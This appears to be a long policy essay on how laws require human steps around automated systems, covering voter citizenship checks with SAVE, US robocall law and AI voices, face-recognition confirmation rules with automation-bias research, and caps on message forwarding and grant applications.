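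Social Security records are a poor source for checking citizenship because immigrants who become citizens don't have to report the change to the Social Security Administration until they want a new card or claim a benefit. Someone who got a Social Security number as a foreign student and became a citizen ten years later may still be listed as a foreigner. DHS warned in 2025 documents that gaps in the data "could cause incomplete or false results".

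Texas flagged 2,724 "potential noncitizens" in its first full check. County officials later confirmed that at least 578 of them (21%) were citizens, according to *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026), published by Democracy Docket, a site founded by a Democratic lawyer. The true share may be higher, because people who never answered the letter they were sent may also be citizens. In Travis County, a quarter of the people flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026).

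Of the 2,724 people flagged, 578 (21%) were cleared as citizens, so a flag is weak evidence for an official deciding what to do about a voter. Supporters can fairly point out that the 578 are only about one in 31,000 of the state's voters, but that share matters less to the official's decision. At $100 each, proper checks on all 2,724 would have cost Texas about $270,000, or $470 for each citizen cleared, which seems a modest price for protecting someone's vote.

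Texas instead gave voters 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration. One naturalised citizen who lost hers said in a sworn statement that she had not known about it. Officials can also mislead the public by announcing the number of flagged voters before anyone has checked the names. Singh (2026), in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*, warns that misuse of the system could erode trust in elections.

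The government answers that SAVE never labels anyone a noncitizen and that states decide whom to remove. It adds that the old system was worse because it could not check voters whose immigration numbers the state did not know. Five states had sued over this before the change, and Texas's attorney general has called the enlarged system "transformational". The improvement is real, but it does not justify making voters do the checking. Knutson reports that DHS has also pressured states to use SAVE by making some disaster and anti-terrorism funding depend on it.

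### How the courts have ruled on SAVE

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the enlarged system on 22 June 2026. She held that people had given their details to the Social Security Administration for work and benefits, so using them to check voters was not a "routine use". The agencies had also started sharing the data five months before publishing the notices that the Privacy Act requires. She also found that the agencies had broken a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act.

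In July, a federal judge in Florida ordered DHS to restore the new features for four states that had won them in a legal settlement. DHS did so but kept them switched off for everyone else. Martinez (2026) reported in *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database* that the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one against reviving the full system, saying that the department had not properly made its argument.

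Three weeks later, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's order while the appeal continues. The majority concluded that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the limits in the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. The 1996 law bars any agency or official, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, from restricting the exchange of information about citizenship or immigration status with the immigration authorities. It also requires those authorities to answer when a state asks about someone's status.

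Justice Jackson, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, argued in dissent that the 1996 law stops officials from obstructing such exchanges but does not cancel restrictions that Congress wrote into other laws. The majority called that distinction illusory, because a restriction has effect only when an official enforces it. The word "notwithstanding" favours the government, but information about citizenship may not include the Social Security numbers and birth dates that the agencies exchange to find it.

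The decision is provisional, and the government could still lose the case. But the legal barrier between the two sets of records has already failed, even though Congress repealed none of it. The ban on searching gun records by name is narrower and more explicit, so it is harder to override by accident.

### Tax and health records for immigration enforcement

The government has also shared records to find people it wants to deport. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people under criminal investigation. Tax law allows this when the request identifies the person and the case. Immigration officers sent a list of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied some 47,000 addresses. Requiring every request to name a person limits the number of requests only if somebody has to prepare each one.

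In November 2025, a federal judge in Washington blocked the transfers, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law. In a separate case in February 2026, the appeals court there declined to block the underlying agreement. A California judge stopped immigration officers from using data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, in the states that had sued. In December 2025, the judge ruled that the officers could have basic details such as addresses but not medical records.

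These transfers may discourage immigrants from filing tax returns or taking a sick child to a doctor. Supporters reply that a government enforcing the law should not have to ignore an address it already holds. The Supreme Court's reasoning about SAVE only partly supports their argument, because the 1996 law concerns citizenship and immigration status, not medical history.

### Germany's limits on analysis

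American privacy law mostly governs whether one agency may give a record to another. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone further and restricted what police may do with records they can already use. Its *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) announced a judgment on two state laws that let police link previously unconnected databases and search across them. Police in Hesse were doing this thousands of times a year with software from the American company Palantir. Hamburg was not yet using its law.

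The court relied on the right to "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide in principle how others use their data. It reasoned that police intrude on this right when they collect data and again when they analyse it together with other data, because the analysis can produce new knowledge about someone. For example, a witness to a burglary may have given police an address, and software might connect it to a suspect in another case. Police therefore need a legal basis for the analysis as well as for the collection.

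How strict that basis must be depends on the data and the method. If a law lets police combine almost any data in almost any way, they may do so only when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life. If the law allows only a few kinds of data and simple searches, a lower threshold is enough. The court considered self-learning systems especially intrusive, partly because people may be unable to tell how the software reached its result.

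This approach resembles the mosaic theory, since both consider what combined records reveal. But the German rule applies even when all the records are in one police computer, where the Privacy Act would generally let any employee see a record they need for their work. The rule also comes from the constitution, so a legislature cannot override it with a clause like the one in the 1996 immigration law. However, judges have to estimate how intrusive an analysis will be before anybody knows what it will find, which leaves police and lawmakers with considerable uncertainty.

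The ruling did not end the use of such software. International IDEA's *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional* (2023) notes that Hamburg's provision became void at once, but the court gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to rewrite its law. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that Bavaria's interior minister took the judgment as confirmation that police could analyse data automatically within limits, and announced that the state would write a new law for its own system.

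## Telephone calls that a person must dial

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars a company from using an automatic dialling system to call a mobile phone without the owner's consent, but its staff may often dial the same number by hand. The Act is therefore a required human step, meaning a rule that a person must perform, check or approve an act before it takes effect. The person is involved earlier than under the 1988 matching law, which requires someone to check a computer's result before an agency cuts a person's benefits. Congress wrote the Act's definition of an automatic dialling system for the machines of 1991, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision most modern systems have fallen outside it.

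### What the Act restricts

Telemarketers in the 1980s used machines that made up phone numbers at random or worked through them in order. Such a machine could ring an emergency line by chance, or tie up every line at a hospital whose numbers ran consecutively. Congress had these machines in mind when it defined an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler, in the Act (*Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* in the U.S. Code). The definition covers equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers by means of "a random or sequential number generator" and can then dial them.

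Except in emergencies, a caller needs prior consent to call a mobile phone using an autodialler or an artificial or prerecorded voice. Consent to advertising calls must be in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 or their actual loss, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly.

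These limits mostly don't apply to calls that a person dials and speaks on. The main exception is the National Do Not Call Registry, set up in 2003. Companies may not make advertising calls to a number on it, even if a person dials, unless they have written consent or an established business relationship. But a debt collector or a pollster can call a registered number if a person dials.

### The human intervention test

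By 2003, call centres had largely replaced random dialling with predictive diallers, which ring several customers from a list at once so that somebody answers just as an agent becomes free. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, decided that these were autodiallers too. It reasoned that the defining feature of an autodialler was "the capacity to dial numbers without human intervention". That phrase is not in the Act, but judges could use it to apply the Act's definition to newer equipment.

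Companies could also avoid the restrictions on autodiallers by having a person launch each call. Debt collectors bought systems in which a "clicker agent" clicked once to start each call, and the software passed any answered call to a colleague. In *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery* (2016), a federal judge in Florida held that one of these systems was not an autodialler because it could not place a call without the click. The federal appeals court in Atlanta reached the same conclusion in 2020 about a system that Hilton used to sell timeshares.

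In 2015 the FCC tried to broaden the definition of an autodialler by ruling that a device's "capacity" included what it could do after someone added software. Commissioner Ajit Pai objected in his dissent that the order dramatically expanded the Act and would mainly benefit trial lawyers. A debt collectors' trade association sued, and in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018) the federal appeals court in Washington struck down that part of the order. The judges reasoned that because anyone can install a dialling app on a smartphone, the FCC's reading made every smartphone an autodialler and its owner a "TCPA-violator-in-waiting". They also complained that the FCC had never made clear whether a machine that needed human intervention could still count as an autodialler.

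### Facebook v. Duguid

Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but Facebook kept texting him warnings that someone had logged in to his account. He could not make the messages stop. When he sued, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. The court treated a machine as an autodialler if it could store numbers and dial them automatically, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA’s Definition of Autodialer* (2021).

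The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). The dispute was partly about grammar. Duguid argued that the words about a number generator applied only to "produce", so a machine that only stored a list could qualify. The Court read them as applying to "store" as well, as the Department of Justice had supported. Facebook's system texted numbers that users had supplied, and it generated none.

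Duguid warned that random number generators were a "senescent technology" and that a definition tied to them would soon cover nothing. The Court replied that this might be true, but it could not rewrite the Act to keep up with technology. It also noted that nearly every modern mobile phone would be an autodialler on his reading. Duguid answered that a phone needs a person to operate it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dismissed this in a footnote to her opinion, writing that every device needs some human intervention, if only to start the program. The Court declined to decide "how much automation is too much".

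The ruling freed most call centres from the restriction, since they dial from lists. Some plaintiffs argued that the restriction still covered software that used random numbers to choose the order of calls, but in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the machine must generate the telephone numbers themselves. After *Duguid*, companies no longer needed a person's click to keep their equipment outside the definition, so a system could dial the whole list automatically.

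Florida tried a broader definition. From July 2021, it required written consent for sales calls made with an automated system for "the selection or dialing" of numbers. A large number of lawsuits followed, many of them against ordinary retailers that had texted their customers. In 2023 the legislature changed "or" to "and", so a system that only dials automatically no longer counts.

### What a click is worth

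A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much protection the human step provided. Assume that one call in ten is answered, each conversation lasts two and a half minutes, and call-centre staff cost $20 an hour. A worker dialling by hand spends 20 seconds finding and entering each number and 25 seconds listening to it ring. Talking adds an average of 15 seconds per call, so the worker makes 60 calls an hour.

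A worker who clicks to launch a call every five seconds makes 720 calls an hour. About 72 people answer, which keeps three colleagues busy talking, or four with some slack. An AI voice system needs no staff to dial or talk. If it costs ten cents per minute of conversation, it can make 90,000 calls an hour on a thousand phone lines for $2,250.

| Method | Calls per worker per hour | Cost per call | Workers needed for 90,000 calls an hour |
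|---|---|---|---|
| Dialling by hand | 60 | 33 cents | 1,500 |
| Clicker with four colleagues | 144 | 14 cents | 625 |
| AI voice, with a person clicking | 720 | 5 cents | 125 |
| AI voice alone | No workers | 2.5 cents | 0 |

These speeds and prices are assumptions, and real campaigns would vary a good deal. But requiring someone to dial by hand clearly limits volume. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, or about 1,600 a second. Dialling that many by hand, at 60 calls an hour each, would take about 440,000 full-time workers.

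The click is a much weaker safeguard. It adds less than three cents to the cost of each call made by an AI voice system. The person clicking has little influence over who gets called, because the software has already chosen. She could refuse to click, but she has five seconds per call and never hears the person who answers, so she is unlikely to learn of a reason to refuse. Similar doubts apply to a click that approves an AI agent's action.

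### AI voices

*Duguid* did not change the Act's other restriction, which requires callers to have consent to use an artificial or prerecorded voice. That restriction applies whatever equipment places the call, so a company cannot avoid it by having a person dial.

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's primary and "save" their votes. Weeks later, the FCC ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that AI-generated voices count as artificial. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), this holds even when a live agent controls the voice. That closes a loophole for some call centres, where a worker presses keys to play recorded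 phrases and can run several conversations at once. The ruling, as quoted by JD Supra, also allows no "carve-out" for technology claimed to be as good as a live agent.

The FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire call $6 million for faking the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the call, paid $1 million for breaking the rules on verifying callers. Neither penalty relied on the new ruling or depended on how the voice was made.

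Text messages are a larger gap. A text has no voice, so an AI system that writes a different message to each person on a list uses neither an artificial voice nor, after *Duguid*, an autodialler. The Do Not Call rules may still apply, but only to advertising.

In August 2024 the FCC proposed defining AI-generated calls and making callers more open about using them. A bill before Congress in 2026 would require robocallers to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human. Disclosure would help people decide whether to hang up, but the call would already have interrupted them.

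### Who decides what the words mean

The FCC's ruling on AI voices carries less weight than when the agency issued it. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (2025) explains that seven federal appeals courts used to treat the FCC's readings of the Act as binding on trial judges. The Supreme Court rejected that approach 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* in June 2025. Judges must now interpret the Act themselves, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect" (decision quoted in the National Law Review's *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders*, 2025).

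The case arose from an outdated definition. The Act restricts advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine", and the FCC had decided that the term did not cover faxes that people receive through an online service. A chiropractic practice stood to lose much of its class action because of that reading.

Judges will probably agree that a synthetic voice is artificial, since that is the word's ordinary meaning. Software that changes a worker's accent as she speaks may be harder to classify. Other FCC positions are already in doubt. In July 2025, a federal judge in Illinois held that one of the Act's provisions on telephone calls does not cover texts, but other judges have disagreed.

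### Changes to the consent rules

Consent protects people only if they can withdraw it. In 2024 the FCC adopted a rule that replying "stop" to one automated message from a company would end all automated messages from that company. It then postponed the rule twice, until January 2027. Banks and consumer groups asked for a change because someone who stopped payment reminders would also lose fraud alerts.

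The FCC set out a replacement in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft for its September meeting. The replacement lets companies treat a "stop" as covering only that category of informational message and name a single method for opting out. The changes took effect on 25 November, according to Gayed's *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (2026).

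Companies had complained that when people could opt out in any reasonable way, staff had to read the unusual requests themselves. The new rule spares companies this work but requires recipients to find the approved method and perhaps repeat it for each category. The National Consumer Law Center accepted a single method provided it was easy and automated.

In a pending request, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI ones, in calls to mobile phones without consent. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports the group's argument that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as a delivery update, which callers may already automate. In comments filed in October, EPIC replied that unwanted political calls are no less disruptive than other unwanted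 calls. The exemption might also be unlawful. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down an exemption for calls that collect government debts because it favoured one kind of speech over others.

### What the robocall counts can show

The usual robocall figures come from YouMail, a call-blocking company that estimates the national total from calls to its own users. It estimated 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 45.9 billion in 2020, 50.5 billion in 2021, 50.3 billion in 2022 and 52.8 billion in 2024. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) implies a rate of about 51 billion a year.

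The total number of calls hardly changed after the Supreme Court decided *Duguid* in April 2021, but the total is a poor measure of the decision's effect. It includes reminders from pharmacies and schools that people agreed to receive, and many illegal calls come from scammers abroad who already ignored the Act before the decision. The total also falls when the authorities stop a large scam and rises again when the callers find new numbers. The Congressional Research Service reports that spoofed, illegal and high-volume calls fell 11% from 2021 to 2022, which it says observers credit to technology that verifies caller ID.

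Automated texts rose much faster, from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. This rise would be expected if *Duguid* had mattered, because it mostly lifted restrictions on texts. But the caller ID checks cover only voice calls, which gave swindlers another reason to switch to texts. A single December is also hard to compare with a yearly average.

Complaints about unwanted calls followed a different pattern again, rising by about 26% nationally in 2025, according to Gephardt (2026) in *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*. None of these series shows how many calls people would have received without the Act, which is the number needed to judge it.

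### Damages and access to the network

Damages for each unlawful call can restrain callers whatever equipment they use. In the example above, AI made a call about 31 cents cheaper than dialling by hand. If one unlawful call in every 1,600 led to a $500 award, the expected penalty would cancel that saving. The total penalty also grows with the number of calls, so a company risks far more by ringing a million wrong numbers than by ringing one. Under the current Act, though, most of these damages still depend on the autodialler definition or on the kind of voice used. Congress could remove that dependence by requiring consent for any large calling or texting campaign, however the caller runs it.

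Damages counted per call can become excessive. A jury found that the marketing company ViSalus had made about 1.85 million unlawful prerecorded calls, which at $500 each came to $925 million. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether an award that large was constitutional. Lawyers also have much more reason to sue solvent companies that made a mistake about consent than swindlers they cannot find.

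The government also has difficulty collecting money from robocallers. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine cases of unpaid robocall penalties to the Justice Department, which actively pursued two. In 2024 a company that had helped place billions of illegal calls agreed to a $10 million penalty but did not have to pay it because it had no money.

The FCC has therefore turned to the phone companies that carry the calls. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,300 of them from a register, and other companies must refuse calls from any company not on it. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers. These measures can stop a caller abroad who would never pay a fine, and they work equally well against an old autodialler and an AI voice. They can also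 cut off a small phone company's honest customers because of one abusive customer.

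## Face matches that people must confirm

Rules on face recognition require a person to decide whether the software is right before anyone acts on its answer, whereas a call-centre worker who clicks to launch a call has nothing to judge. The software compares a picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera, with a database of known faces and returns the faces most similar to it. The European Union's AI Act will require two people to confirm a match, with an exception for police. Many American police departments let officers treat a match only as a lead, which they must then investigate.

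The American rules require officers to investigate a face match as a lead, which can take days. But officers have sometimes arrested people after only comparing two photos, which takes seconds.

### The European two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the AI Act applies to remote biometric identification systems, which the European Commission's *Recital 17* defines as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by checking them against a database. The definition excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with her passport photo.

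An organisation that uses remote identification may not act on a result until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text in Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight*. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The word "separately" suggests that each person should decide independently. But the article does not expressly stop the second person from seeing what the first decided, and one of the Act's recitals allows the system's operator to be one of the two.

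The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It applies where lawmakers, rather than the officer in charge, have decided in EU or national law that two separate checks are disproportionate. Still, a false match in these fields can get someone arrested or deported. Article 26(10) of the Act gives some protection by barring police who search recorded footage from making a legally harmful decision about someone based on the system's output alone, but it does not specify how much other evidence they need.

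The two-person rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 with the other duties for high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. This amending law has been in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties will now apply to biometric systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

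### What Detroit requires before an arrest

In the United States, police departments write most of the rules themselves. Like the 1988 law on benefit matches, these rules usually require evidence from a source other than the computer. The most detailed set comes from a lawsuit against Detroit.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to security footage, and a contractor who had seen the thief only on video then picked Williams out of a photo line-up. The city agreed to pay him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and to change its procedures. The settlement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), sets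 out what police must do:

1. They may run a search only on a still image, and only for a serious violent crime or a first-degree home invasion.
2. If an examiner finds a likely match, a second examiner and a supervisor must also sign off on it.
3. Before showing a witness any photos, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence, independent of the match, links the person to the crime.
4. An officer who does not know which photo shows the suspect presents them one at a time, to someone who saw the culprit in person.
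5. Even if the witness picks the suspect, police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders before they make an arrest or request a warrant.

A report on the match must accompany the warrant request and list anything that makes the original picture unreliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. The prosecutor and the magistrate can then see how police found their suspect.

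The third and fifth steps address a problem specific to face recognition. The software picks someone who looks like the culprit, so a witness may pick the same person for the same reason. The ACLU (2024), the civil liberties group that represented Williams, calls this "a rigged lineup". The first step would have prevented Williams's arrest, because shoplifting is not on its list of crimes.

These rules restore people's role in selecting and refusing requests, as well as the work involved. Examiners must reject a request if the picture is too poor, and the commanders' form has a box marked "denied". The court can enforce the settlement for four years, and the city may not propose weakening the new protections during that time. The police also had to audit their cases back to 2017 and tell prosecutors about arrests that lacked independent evidence.

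The Detroit Police Department describes its three sign-offs as independent in a statement quoted in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement over use of facial recognition*. But its directive does not require the second examiner to compare the faces before learning the first examiner's conclusion, although it requires that kind of blindness for line-ups.

### Arrests without an investigation

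The Washington Post investigated whether police follow their own rules. *AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests*, a summary of the investigation, reports that the Post found 75 departments that used face recognition, and that records from 40 of them showed arrests linked to matches. Only 23 departments gave enough detail to show what officers did after a match. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that 15 of those 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without other evidence.

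That is nearly two-thirds of the 23 departments, but the count does not show how often officers skip the checks, because a department that did so once counts the same as one that does it every week. Some of the people arrested may also have been guilty. In Florence, Kentucky, police relied on uncorroborated matches in at least four cases, with mixed outcomes.

Journalists and lawyers have publicly identified at least 17 wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, list 14 people whom police arrested between 2019 and 2025, and in June 2026 the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* put the total at 15. The list of 14 omits three other cases:

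- Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days in 2024 over a cheque fraud, according to the AI Incident Database;
- a Jacksonville father whose case cost him $45,000, as reported by Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*;
- Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence arrested in 2024.

The true number is probably higher, since few departments keep records of their searches. Nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many arrests followed correct matches.

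In at least seven of the 14 cases, police went from the match to a photo line-up, and the witness chose the wrong person. In others, an officer confirmed the match only by looking at the photos. Officers also overlooked differences that should have made them doubt the match. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant. Police in New York arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

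A match can also look more reliable as people pass it on. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, so the software's match looked to them like an identification by another police force. Williams spent six months in jail after detectives compared the photos, thought she looked like the fraudster, and did not check whether she had been in Maryland.

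Yu and Wessler say the detectives did not tell the court about the software when they applied for a warrant. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who do this are "hiding or burying the unreliable step". The omission also makes the magistrate's power to refuse a warrant much less useful, because a magistrate cannot question a step that officers have not disclosed.

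Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail after facial recognition software linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She had proof she was in Tennessee at the time. Vagle argues in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that a quick answer from a computer replaced "laborious and expensive" police work that would easily have cleared her. In September 2026 she sued Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

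Courts may now start to penalise officers for failing to confirm a match. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit against a Florence detective continue. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to believe that no magistrate would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case is at an early stage. According to Osorio's complaint, the department already had a rule that a match was only a lead.

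### How a machine's answer changes people's judgement

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Psychologists study this in face recognition by showing volunteers two photos, asking whether both show the same person, and telling them what a machine concluded. Even without a machine, the average person gets 20% to 30% of unfamiliar faces wrong in standard tests, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025).

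Hua and colleagues gave 129 people 78 pairs of photos and showed each pair for two, five or ten seconds. The participants first gave their own answer, then saw the machine's and could change their minds. The machine was right 92.3% of the time, and the researchers had told the participants so. Seeing its answer made people more accurate on average at all three viewing times, and helped most when they had the least time. But they still did worse than the machine alone, and when it was wrong, its answer made them less accurate.

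So giving an answer first did not fully protect people from the machine's mistakes, and neither did having ten seconds instead of two. But the photos had disappeared by the time participants saw the machine's answer, so they could not look again, as a police examiner could. Each person also saw only six wrong answers from the machine, all on pairs that the underlying software had found relatively difficult.

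Another option is to hide the machine's answer unless someone asks for it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this on 80 people, who each judged 160 pairs. The machine's answer appeared beside the photos for half the pairs. For the rest, participants had to press a key to see it, which they did about a quarter of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the machine was wrong, the odds of a correct decision were roughly twice as high when people chose not to see its answer as when it appeared automatically. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because people probably asked for help with the pairs they found hardest. When they did ask and the machine was wrong, they did no better than when its answer appeared automatically.

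A human colleague's answer can have the same effect. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a decision attributed to a computer, some saw one attributed to a person, and others saw none. The decision influenced ratings equally whether volunteers believed it came from a computer or a person. This is a problem for any rule that lets a second checker see the first checker's conclusion.

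The volunteers in these studies had little at stake, whereas a detective may take more care when someone's freedom depends on the result. But experience alone may not help much. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that passport officers are not necessarily better at matching faces than the general public, although trained forensic examiners are. Police also work with worse pictures than most laboratories use. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), people relied on the machine more when masks covered part of the faces.

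### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If the second checker always follows the first, both will confirm 20%, the same as one checker alone.

Most pairs of checkers will fall in between. Let r be the share of cases in which the second checker copies the first. The share of false matches that pass is 0.2 × (r + 0.2 × (1 − r)), which simplifies to 0.04 + 0.16r. The table also assumes that each checker, when judging alone, wrongly rejects 20% of true matches.

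| What the second checker does | False matches confirmed, per 1,000 | True matches confirmed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every case alone | 40 | 640 |
| Copies the first checker half the time | 120 | 720 |
| Always copies the first checker | 200 | 800 |

Two independent checkers therefore reject more true matches than a single checker does, 360 of every 1,000 compared with 200. The extra rejections may be acceptable if detectives only have to go back to other evidence, but they could also leave a violent offender free for longer.

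The 4% figure is probably too optimistic for police work. Two people who never confer can still make the same mistake because they are looking at the same photos. The software also picks the faces most like the suspect's from a large database, so its false matches are lookalikes and may fool people more than 20% of the time.

Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance avoids this weakness. Checking where Lipps was on the day of the fraud would have cleared her no matter how closely she resembled the culprit. If a first checker wrongly confirmed 20% of innocent people, and an alibi check independently failed to clear 20% of those, about 4% of the innocent people would still be wrongly confirmed.

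### Whether human checks excuse bad systems

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that such policies can make matters worse. People mostly cannot provide the oversight required, he says, because they are poor at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Yet the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, since officials can point to the human check as a safeguard. If something goes wrong, the agency and the seller can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

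The Lipps case partly fits this description. Vagle quotes the software's manufacturer as saying that trained police must independently corroborate its results. That is sound advice, but it leaves the police responsible for the error, and the manufacturer can keep selling the product to departments that ignore it. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* likewise attributes the fault to how police use the technology. But if many departments misuse a tool in the same way, a buyer should expect the same misuse rather than rely on the instructions.

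Defenders of human checks can reply that most of the failures involved badly designed checks. An officer who glances at two photos after hearing that a computer has matched them is hardly checking anything. A better procedure would require independent evidence, hide the first checker's answer from the second, allow enough time, and let either refuse to confirm the match.

Some of these measures are better supported than others. The case for requiring independent evidence is the strongest, because such evidence can expose a mistake that nobody could see in the photos. Blind review also has some support. Kokje and colleagues describe earlier research in which combining the separate judgements of one forensic examiner and an algorithm produced perfect accuracy on a test. Extra time seems to help people judge faces, but Hua and colleagues found that a wrong answer still misled the people who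 had the most time. The authority to refuse is hard to assess without knowing how often people use it.

Detroit's history suggests that adding signatures is not enough. The department says it introduced the three sign-offs after Williams's arrest, yet its officers wrongly arrested Woodruff in February 2023. The 2024 settlement also required evidence beyond the match and the line-up. None of the later arrests on Yu and Wessler's list took place in Detroit. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because most wrongful arrests may never become public.

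Green proposes that agencies show that a human check works before they adopt an algorithm, and then seek public approval. For face recognition, a department could mix known false matches into its examiners' ordinary work and count how many they confirm. It could test pairs of examiners the same way to see whether the second catches the first one's mistakes. Detroit's settlement requires weekly reports on how many searches police run and how many produce leads, but the directive does not require such a test. The court can enforce the settlement only until June 2028, after which the department can ask the city's police board to relax the rules.

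## Limits on forwarding messages and on submitting applications

Checking a face match takes judgement, and the people who do it often get it wrong. A cap on volume avoids that problem, because a computer can count messages or applications without anyone having to judge which are harmful. The messaging app WhatsApp has limited message forwarding since 2018, before generative AI was in wide use. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, began limiting scientists to six grant applications a year, after some apparently used AI to produce dozens.

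The WhatsApp limit is weaker than the NIH limit. WhatsApp restricts how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, but the user can forward the same message again, so the limit slows forwarding without capping the total. NIH refuses a seventh application no matter how much work the scientist is willing to do.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp at first let people forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once. In 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread through the app in India, and mobs killed people they suspected. That July the company cut the limit to five chats in India and 20 elsewhere, and in January 2019 it extended the five-chat limit worldwide. Forwarding fell by 25% globally, according to Gadgets 360.

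In April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, WhatsApp set a stricter limit for "highly forwarded" messages, meaning those already forwarded five or more times, so that users could send them to only one chat at a time. The limit was meant to slow viral messages and give "truth a chance to catch up with falsehoods", as MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) put it. WhatsApp could not single out false messages because encryption prevents it from reading any of them, but the app can count forwards without anyone reading the text.

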